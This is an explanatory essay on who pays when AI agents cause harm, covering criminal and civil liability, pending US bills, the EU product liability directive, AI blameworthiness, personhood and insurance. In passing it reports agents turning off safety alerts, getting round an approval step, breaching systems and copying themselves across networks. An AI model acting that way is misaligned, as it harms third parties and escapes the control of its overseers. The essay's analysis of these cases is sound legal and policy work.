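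Legislatures can also create crimes that don't require intention. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was convicted after rats got into food at one of its warehouses. His authority to prevent or correct the problem was enough to make him guilty, and he was fined $250. The same statute covers medicines, so if the distributor had sold the spoiled stock, its chief executive might in theory be guilty of a minor offence without having heard of the agent.

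Prison is possible as well. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a railway supervisor in Alaska was at home when a worker's digger hit an unprotected oil pipeline and polluted a river. An appeals court upheld his conviction for negligently causing the spill and his six-month prison sentence. So American law can already punish someone for carelessly supervising dangerous work that another person did, though Congress has not extended this kind of liability from oil spills in rivers to break-ins by software.

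### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would make such a choice. It would amend the CFAA so that operators and developers could face criminal and civil liability when their agents hack. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), describes a separate test for each:

| Party | When it would be liable |
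|---|---|
| Operator | It knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| Developer | It failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack |

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for attempts and conspiracies, and the penalties would include prison. According to the headline of Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, developers must put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Murphy has also said that executives could go to jail.

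In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley himself says that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The "should have known" in the Taiwanese account is the language of negligence, under which a developer could be guilty without being aware of any danger. Recklessness requires that awareness, but this requirement would rarely protect the big AI companies, because they test their models' hacking ability and publish the scores. Their trials would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. A jury would find that hard to judge when the techniques change every few months, and harder still if the developer has released a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

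The test for operators is harder for the prosecution to meet. Someone who sets an agent running and never checks on it may not know that it will hack anything, so the bill could fail to cover inattentive operators unless courts also apply the doctrine of wilful blindness.

Reports conflict on whether the senators had introduced the bill by the start of October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to. Like Senator Warner's bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passes, prosecutors could not use it against anyone for the Hugging Face breach, because the US Constitution forbids Congress to make past conduct criminal.

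Bailey doubts that a special rule for AI would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply to every technology. Congress could meet that objection with a smaller change, by making it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access with any tool, including a worm, a script or an agent. In a future case like OpenAI's, the jury would then have to decide what the people who restarted the tests knew about the risk.

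## Should developers and operators pay for harm even when they took care?

If a jury acquitted everyone at OpenAI, Hugging Face would still be left with the cost of rebuilding its machines. Civil courts can order compensation without finding that anyone had a guilty mind, but they usually require someone to have been careless. A victim who proves exactly what an agent did can therefore get nothing if the companies behind it took sensible precautions. Some American legislators want developers to pay even then, and the European Union has partly adopted this approach.

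### What the victim must prove

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person in the defendant's position would have taken, which can fall well short of the best anyone could do. An integrator that tested its agent, read complaints about it and required a person to approve changes to safety equipment would probably have a good defence, even if the agent found a way round the approval.

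A company can be found negligent even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but an American appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a passer-by. Nobody could say what had gone wrong, but barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. This inference is harder to make about AI agents, which sometimes do damage even when everyone has been careful.

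Product liability focuses on the product instead of the manufacturer's conduct. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* describes the three kinds of defect that American courts recognise. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a steering wheel that jams in one car out of thousands, and the manufacturer must pay even if it took all possible care. A design defect is present in every copy, and the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A product can also be defective because it lacked a warning about a danger the manufacturer should have foreseen. Design and warning claims are fairly close to negligence in practice, since both depend on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done.

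An agent's faults are usually design faults, because every copy of a model is the same. This makes it easier to make a case against the integrator than against the developer. In the medicine case, a claimant could point to an obvious and cheap alternative design, in which the agent must ask before changing a safety setting. It would be much harder to describe the better model that the developer should have sold, because nobody knows how to train a model that never drops a safeguard.

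American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In a case against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal court allowed a product liability claim to proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court treated the chatbot app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Other judges may disagree, since this was an early ruling by a single trial court.

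The fullest form of strict liability requires neither carelessness nor a defect. If a contractor's blasting throws a rock through a neighbour's roof, the contractor pays, however carefully it laid the charges. Under the 2010 Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Booking flights with an agent fails both requirements. Running agents trained to exploit software, with their usual filters off, is a better candidate. But copying someone's files isn't physical harm, so even this rule might not help Hugging Face.

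| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must prove | Carelessness that caused the harm | A defect that caused the harm | That the activity caused the harm |
| Defendant's main answers | It took reasonable care; the victim was partly at fault | The product was not defective; someone altered it later | Something else caused the harm; the victim accepted the risk |
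| Who pays | Whoever was careless | The manufacturer and often the seller | Whoever carried on the activity |

### The harm that careful people cause

Judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

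Suppose an operator wants to deploy an agent that has a 5% chance of causing someone else a $2 million loss. The average loss is $100,000 per deployment. For $40,000, the operator can add a safety check that reduces the chance to 1% and the average loss to $20,000. The check costs half of the $80,000 it saves on average, so leaving it out is careless.

Under negligence, the threat of liability should persuade the operator to buy the check. If the operator didn't buy it, the check would have prevented four out of five losses, so a court would normally find that the operator's carelessness had probably caused the loss. An operator that buys the check avoids this liability, but one deployment in a hundred still ends in a $2 million loss, which the victim bears.

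This remaining risk affects whether the deployment is worthwhile at all. Say the operator makes $12,000 after paying for the check, and harm to others is the only effect on anyone outside the firm. These are the average results per deployment:

| Rule | What the operator does | Operator | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Deploys without the check | +$52,000 | −$100,000 | −$48,000 |
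| Negligence | Deploys with the check | +$12,000 | −$20,000 | −$8,000 |
| Strict liability | Doesn't deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability, the operator would still buy the check if it deployed, because spending $40,000 would save it $80,000 in compensation. But it would also have to pay the remaining $20,000, which would turn its $12,000 gain into an $8,000 loss, so it would not deploy. That is the right result here, because the deployment costs other people more than the operator gains. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell set out the general point that negligence gives people a reason to be careful but not a reason to do a risky thing less often.

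The result changes if the deployment also helps people who don't pay for it. Suppose cheaper storage lets small pharmacies stock medicines that patients would otherwise have to travel for. This is worth $15,000 per deployment to the patients, but the operator can't charge them for it. The deployment is now worth having overall, because its benefits of $12,000 and $15,000 exceed the $20,000 of harm by $7,000. Under negligence the operator goes ahead. Under strict liability it still expects to lose $8,000 and stops, because it must pay for the harm to strangers but isn't paid for the benefit to patients.

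With these figures, strict liability gives the better result if the outside benefit is below $8,000, and negligence does if it is above that. A government could in principle keep strict liability and pay operators for the benefit, but it would first have to measure that benefit.

Some agents benefit people other than their operators much more than others do. If MJ Rathbun had fixed scientific software well, thousands of researchers would have gained and the operator would have earned nothing, so even modest strict liability could have discouraged the project. Most of the benefit of an ordinary cost-cutting agent goes to the firm that runs it, or to customers who pay that firm. The argument about lost benefits is therefore a good reason to be careful about imposing strict liability on research and volunteer projects, but it is much weaker for a distributor using an agent to cut its storage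 bill.

### When the proof is inside the company

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gives a different argument for strict liability. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it says that proving negligence or a defect is an "impossible burden" for victims because the relevant choices about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few companies.

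A victim can sometimes prove negligence, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. But the documents help only if the victim can afford experts to read them, and an expert may not be able to say what reasonable care required when the technology was six months old. Strict liability avoids that dispute. It also gives companies a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about, such as spending another year on research before releasing the model.

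Still, the difficulty of proving carelessness is a reason to make it easier to prove, and legislators can do that without making careful companies pay. They can require companies to keep test records, and treat a missing record the way Yao suggests treating a missing log. They can also make every company prove that it was careful. A company that had taken reasonable care could then win its case by producing its records.

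The institute's other main argument is that advanced AI resembles blasting or handling toxic chemicals, because a high degree of risk remains even with safeguards. This is the $20,000 problem on a much larger scale. People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no accident record exists to settle the question. But strict liability requires less agreement about the likelihood than a licensing rule or a ban would, because a company that considers a catastrophe almost impossible should expect to pay almost nothing under it.

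That reply works only if the company can pay for the harm. A developer with $50 billion can't lose more than that, so a possible $500 billion disaster gives it no more reason to take care than a $50 billion one, unless the law also requires it to buy insurance.

### When the operator could have prevented it

Making the developer pay for everything can give others less reason to be careful. Suppose the $40,000 check is a separate temperature alarm that only the distributor can install. If the developer must pay for all spoiled stock, the distributor saves $40,000 by leaving out the alarm, and the developer's expected bill rises by $80,000. The developer could offer a discount to customers who install alarms, but it may have thousands of customers and may never have seen their warehouses.

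The usual solution is to make careless operators contribute, either by reducing the damages they receive when they are the victims or by letting the developer recover a share from them after compensating someone else. Both rules bring back some of the arguments about carelessness that strict liability was supposed to avoid, but these are now between two businesses and need not delay the victim's payment.

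Pearson (2026) argues instead for a "negligence shield" to protect end users, because AI models are so complex, unpredictable and quick to change. This argument fits Heyneman, who could hardly have tested his agent before going to bed. It is less persuasive for someone who tells an agent not to ask questions, because people can see why that is unwise without understanding the model.

Shrestha would have courts decide case by case whether the developer or the user is liable. A court would first ask whether the harm resulted from the AI's own judgement or from something the developer designed or the user modified. If it came from the AI's judgement, the court would weigh various factors to decide whether the developer or the user had more influence on the decision. An advantage of this test is that either could be the right person to sue. But an agent's judgement is largely a product of its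 training and instructions, so the court may not be able to separate it from what the developer designed or the user modified, as the first step requires.

### How much of the existing law needs to change?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses the kind of economic reasoning above to argue that AI is mostly like other products and that legal scholars exaggerate the differences. AI raises special difficulties mainly when a system is very complex or opaque, or when many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for them. These difficulties call for adjustments to existing law rather than a new system.

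Herbosch answers the common complaint that AI makes causation impossible to prove by comparing AI cases to medical malpractice. Doctors often can't say whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment, but courts have found ways to decide. The comparison works for an agent that gives bad advice, where the doubt is about what would have happened otherwise. When an agent takes thousands of steps, the victim may also struggle to prove what did happen, although the log should help.

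He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would make a large practical difference, because the claimant would no longer need to describe a safer design. But a manufacturing defect normally affects one item and not the others, while every copy of a badly trained model has the same fault. One could reply that the data fell short of what the developer intended, like a batch of bad steel. That works for mislabelled data, but less well for an agent that learned to pursue its target too single-mindedly even though nothing was wrong with its training.

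Herbosch limited his article to systems that perform specific, targeted tasks. Long-horizon agents now write software, negotiate and buy things in the same run, and they are less like the products courts have dealt with than those systems are. His general approach may still be right for them, but comparing AI systems with ordinary products is harder now than it was in 2025.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached a similar conclusion about English law in its final legal statement on AI harms. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The statement does not bind courts, but judges may well find it persuasive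 because there are few decided cases.

Read by itself, that sentence goes further than negligence does. Every motorist can foresee an accident, but a careful motorist who has one isn't negligent. A developer could likewise foresee that its agent might delete a customer's files, take every reasonable precaution, and still see it happen. The taskforce also thinks that much depends on the AI's abilities and on how closely people supervised it or should have, which suggests that reasonable care still matters. The safest reading is probably that the AI's autonomy is not an excuse by itself.

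The taskforce is more lenient towards developers and deployers when a person misuses an AI. They are unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for them to be liable. Long-horizon agents usually run on general-purpose models, so English law would protect their developers quite well against claims about misuse, but rather poorly against claims about what the agents do by themselves.

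A victim's carelessness can reduce the damages but never eliminate them. The taskforce's examples are a user who ignores an AI system's warnings and one who doesn't step in when errors first appear. A business that loses money through its own agent will therefore probably be asked who was monitoring the agent.

The taskforce also mentions strict product liability, but this may not help much in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and it is doubtful whether an agent that people use over the internet counts as either.

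### What legislators propose

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better. On 9 October 2026, a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't specify what would happen if they failed to do so.

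Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Taken literally, this describes strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. Existing law mostly does not impose it on AI companies. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. If the administration wants strict liability, the law will probably have to change.

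Several people have drafted laws that would make developers and operators pay for harm even when they took care. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Roll Call reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

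The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for disasters, and its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would cover lesser harms through product liability. Neither bill is law, but the European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products already is.

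| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays | For which harms | Is reasonable care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 | Developer; sometimes the deployer | Damage to property, injury, financial and reputational loss, mental distress | Not if the product was defective |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Harm that agents cause to third parties | No |
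| ARCH Act | Model bill, July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes only | No |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill, July 2026 | Developers, distributors and deployers | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | Not by itself, but it helps to show there was no defect |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | In force; applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software makers; sometimes importers and sellers | Injury, and damage to consumers' property and data | No, but there is a defence for defects nobody could have discovered |

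The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee after its introduction on 29 September 2025, according to Congress.wiki. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in early January unless it passes. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects sweeping changes to AI liability if Congress adopts the Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

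#### Who would pay

All these texts place liability mainly on the developer, but they define "developer" differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would normally include the integrator. A deployer is liable as if it were a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. It can also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money. Otherwise, once a solvent developer is in the case, the court must dismiss the deployer if the deployer asks.

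Under this bill, a distributor that used an agent as intended but never read its summaries would usually owe nothing. The victim could probably still sue the distributor for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. But that would require a second kind of claim, and many victims would pursue only the developer, so the bill gives careless operators little reason to install alarms.

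The ARCH Act covers far fewer companies, only those that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and control a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Integrators, deployers and users are exempt unless they belong to the same corporate group, though they can still be liable under other laws. The institute argues that big developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't properly test or fix the model. The bill would therefore void any contract in which another firm agrees to cover the developer's liability.

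The institute's other bill spreads liability more widely. If the model was defective, a victim could collect the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of it. When those responsible later divide the cost among themselves, the court must consider how much each knew about the model's behaviour and risks. That seems sensible for agents, because the developer may have seen a problem in testing that no operator had heard of.

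#### Which harms count

The AI LEAD Act covers far more than ordinary product liability, including financial and reputational injury, so Heyneman and Shambaugh could both at least try to sue under it. It would also apply to any suit filed after the bill became law, even over earlier harm, according to the summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Hugging Face could therefore sue under it over the July breach, although OpenAI would presumably challenge that in court.

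Under the ARCH Act, a catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The loss at a single cold store would be far too small to qualify. But the bill adds up property damage over twelve months, so if one model spoiled $1 million of medicine at each of 1,001 distributors in a year, the total would qualify. The first distributor's customer would have no strict liability claim in January but might have one by December. It seems odd for a victim's rights to depend on how many strangers suffer the same accident, though any threshold has awkward effects.

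According to Wu's (2026) Semafor report, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The focus on third parties makes sense because an operator can choose its agent, negotiate a contract and decide what the agent may access, while a stranger such as Shambaugh can do none of these things. Herbosch makes a related point about control, contrasting a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI.

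The European directive protects individuals, not companies. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. The customer that lost $1 million of stock could not claim, but a patient who became ill from a spoiled dose could.

#### Which defences remain

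The AI LEAD Act makes the developer of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product pay even if it exercised "all possible care". How strict this is depends on what makes an agent defective. A victim who claims that the developer designed the system carelessly must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill doesn't make clear whether the same requirement applies to strict liability claims. If it does, developers can defend themselves by showing that nobody knew how to build a safer model.

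The bill does help victims of an agent's unexpected behaviour in two ways. It defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer can't easily argue that an agent's unexpected step had nothing to do with its design. It also lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind, much as the court did in the barrel of flour case.

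Both of the institute's bills rule out the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Under its product liability bill, a court must consider whether the model gave people a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and override it. A control that is impractical to use under realistic conditions, such as an approval button that appears every 22 seconds, would not protect the developer from liability. Developers must also keep test results and logs for six years, and a judge may draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce them.

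The EU directive takes a similar approach to evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

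But the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove it in some circumstances. As with foreseeability, whether anybody could have discovered an agent's defect depends on how broadly one describes the defect, so the description could decide whether a careful company pays.

The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. A large enough update may count as a new product, so few agents are likely to stay under the old rules for long.

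In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped the victims that the first leaves out. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A European company whose stock an agent has spoiled must therefore rely on its contract or its own country's rules about fault.

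## Could the AI agent itself be held responsible?

The rules discussed so far all make a person or a company pay, even though the agent chose to turn off the alerts. If a warehouse clerk had made that choice, a manager would at least have spoken to the clerk about it. Whether an agent can deserve blame is a separate question from whether a victim should be able to sue it. A newborn can own a house and be a party to a lawsuit but deserves no blame, so the law could make agents legal persons without treating them as blameworthy.

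### What it takes to deserve blame

We blame the clerk and not the weather because the clerk could understand why the alerts mattered and could have left them on for that reason. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that blame is part of how people deal with one another. We resent an insult and expect whoever insulted us to explain or apologise. With a very young child or a badly deluded person, we drop that expectation and try to manage or treat them instead.

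List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that something need not be human to deserve blame. It needs the same knowledge and control that a human would need, and it must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement. List thinks some companies already qualify. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, so an outsider can give the company a reason to stop doing something, and the company can respond.

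One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that seemed to match the disaster. Blaming the company itself might have filled that gap in responsibility. But List warns that wanting someone to blame doesn't make a thing blameworthy, because by that reasoning we could also blame hurricanes.

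An obvious objection is that a company's moral understanding comes from its staff. When a ferry company regrets its safety record, someone who works there understands what that means, but an AI agent has no such human inside it. List replies that responsibility depends on whether the whole system responds to reasons, however it does so. This shows that software could one day qualify as responsible, but not that any software does now.

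List judged in 2021 that existing AI systems fell well short. The agents of 2026 appear to come closer. They can explain why spoiled medicines matter as well as most people can, and MJ Rathbun posted an apology for its attack on Shambaugh. But language models learn from many human apologies, so producing one is weak evidence of understanding. An agent would provide better evidence if, once given a reason, it changed its conduct in new situations where the reason applied. The older models that Köbis and colleagues tested responded better to a flat prohibition than to a reminder about fairness. That looks more like obeying an order than understanding the reason for it, though many employees do the same.

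Agents can also lack the knowledge that blame requires. The Claude models that got into three organisations' systems had been wrongly told they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat what they found as part of the test.

It is hard to say what we would be blaming. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in models from other companies to help. Three months later the FBI calls, because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and the others insist that they followed their instructions. A clerk who remembers a mistake and is ashamed of it may behave differently next time, but a model usually keeps no memory of a run once it ends, so a new copy would be reprimanded for something it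 doesn't remember. The developer can act on the complaint by retraining the model.

Current agents therefore meet some of the requirements for blame, but nobody has shown that they meet enough of them. Ruling out AI responsibility entirely was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. The more practical worry is that people readily blame machines, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did, and a company in trouble might welcome this.

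List argues that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on that responsibility in full. A reply to him, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that demanding "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. This seems right for the medicine case, where the distributor needs an agent that leaves the alerts alone and can test for that without deciding whether the agent has a conscience. The reply also questions whether an agreement to transfer responsibility can fill a gap in responsibility by itself. Such an agreement can certainly fill a gap in compensation, though, just as motor insurers pay for crashes they did not cause.

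### What legal personhood would add

A company can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Someone with a claim against it doesn't have to find its thousands of shareholders, who normally lose only what they invested. This works fairly well because most companies have assets to lose and people who will defend the company in court.

To be worth suing, an agent would need money of its own, an identity that survives copying and updates, and someone to receive court papers and argue its case. No agent has these by right. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction. The law could grant agents some of the rights of legal persons without others, such as the right to hold a bank account but not free speech or a vote. It could also give agents duties without any rights, as O'Keefe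 and colleagues suggest.

The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider, among several options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament meant this for the long run, and in the same resolution it placed responsibility with humans for the time being. The Commission never turned the suggestion into a proposal.

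Critics objected that an electronic person would mainly protect the humans behind it. If the robot owes the money, its owner doesn't, and a careful owner will make sure the robot has little money. A similar problem arose with the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing large sums to banks and metal traders. The House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its creditors had no claim against the governments. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they rarely do. Judges had no precedent for doing so with an entity as unusual as the Tin Council, and an electronic person would be at least as unusual.

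Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this problem with the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identified humans own, with the owners' names on a public record. Every act on the A-corp's behalf must carry a secure digital certificate, and any act that carries one counts as the A-corp's own. The A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had acted outside its role, because the sub-agent would not exist in law. They also expect A-corps to solve the counting problem. They reason that agents need money to reach their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents that have the same goals, and would avoid conduct that might make it liable for damages.

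The certificate is a good idea whatever one thinks of the rest. The prediction about incentives is much more speculative, because it assumes agents that protect their resources over time. The distributor's agent had 90 days to cut storage costs and no evident goal beyond that deadline. There is also some tension with proposals to limit agents' wealth, since an agent needs wealth to be worth suing but can do more harm with it if it goes wrong. An article in AI Frontiers, which followed a workshop in August 2026, discusses restricting what agents can do in the financial system so that rogue ones cannot acquire large amounts of money.

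Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as the default, is the weakest part of the scheme. They rely on existing exceptions to hold owners liable for harm they could have prevented, and argue that charging an owner for harm that nobody could practically have prevented deters nothing. But as Shavell's argument shows, such liability can deter people from running an agent whose risks outweigh its benefits. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

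Personhood makes more sense for an agent that has no owner, or none that anyone can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares such agents to ships. If a ship damages a pier and its owner is on another continent, the authorities can arrest the ship and a court can hear the claim against it. Ownerless agents are no longer entirely hypothetical. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. But arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and has to dock somewhere, which may not be true of an agent. If a court could locate an agent's digital wallet, it could probably seize the contents without calling the agent a person. Personhood wouldn't help if there were no wallet, because the court would still have nothing to seize.

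American legislators have mostly opposed AI personhood. Idaho banned it in 2022, along with personhood for animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota considered a ban but adopted only a general definition of "person". The Idaho and Utah laws leave corporate personhood alone, so they don't obviously stop anyone from forming an ordinary company and letting an agent run most of it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of American court decisions that found little support for extending personhood to AI as a legal fiction. It also identifies a growing view that the good reasons for AI personhood would be reasons to treat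 an AI as a being with rights of its own, which is a separate matter from who pays for damage an agent causes.

### Putting money behind an agent

What the victim needs is a source of money, and the law can require one without making the agent a person. The simplest way is a deposit. Suppose that the distributor had to put $50,000 into a locked account before starting its agent. The customer loses $1 million of medicines, and everything then depends on whether the deposit is a limit on what the customer can claim or only the first instalment:

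| Arrangement | From the deposit | From others | Customer's uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deposit is the limit | $50,000 | $0 | $950,000 |
| The distributor owes the rest but has only $200,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $750,000 |
| The distributor owes the rest and can pay | $50,000 | $950,000 | $0 |
| An insurer covers losses above the deposit | $50,000 | $950,000 | $0 |

If the deposit is the limit, it also weakens the distributor's incentive to take care. Suppose a $10,000 alarm would cut the chance of losing the medicines from 5% to 1%. It would save the customer $40,000 on average, so it is worth buying. But the distributor can't lose more than $50,000, so the alarm reduces its expected loss by only $2,000, from $2,500 to $500, and it won't buy the alarm. A deposit of $1 million would solve this, but it would lock up that money for an event that will probably never happen.

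Insurance is cheaper because many operators share the cost of the few disasters. Before the insurer's expenses, cover for the $950,000 above the deposit should cost about $47,500 without the alarm and $9,500 with it. An insurer that checks for alarms therefore gives the distributor a good reason to buy one. The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, like car insurance, with a fund to pay victims when a robot was uninsured. It also suggested limiting liability for those who paid into such a fund, which would bring back the problem in the table's first row unless the fund was large.

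Compulsory cover works only if insurers will sell it, and in 2025 and 2026 they were unsure about doing so. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Their caution is understandable because one bad model update could cause thousands of claims in the same week, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of one another and insurers have a century of data on them.

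Other firms began selling insurance for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected, which might pay if, for instance, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining insurance for agents with audits against a safety standard. Cover that depends on a drop in performance is a poor fit for long-horizon agents. The distributor's agent may have been just as likely to turn off the alerts on day 1 as on day 61, in which case its performance had not dropped.

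Ordinary insurance policies may cover some of what agents do. The Casualty Actuarial Society sorts hypothetical mishaps into existing types of insurance. An agent leaking its login details falls under cyber insurance, while misreading a shared inbox and sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong person falls under professional liability. Spoiled stock would more naturally come under the policy that a warehouse buys for its customers' goods. The distributor should check that policy for an AI exclusion before letting an agent control the thermostat.

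Some proposals would have software hold the deposit. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that agents today cannot own assets, and suggests that they instead pledge their reputation, recorded as a score on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can easily alter). Defaulting would damage the score. This might discourage an agent from cheating its regular trading partners, but it would not give the customer money to replace the medicines, and an operator could start again with a new agent. Xu also describes smart contracts, programs that hold money and release it when a set condition is met. They suit conditions that a computer can check, such as the delivery of a file. People could argue for a year about whether the agent or a faulty compressor spoiled the medicines, and a program holding the deposit would have to wait for the answer.

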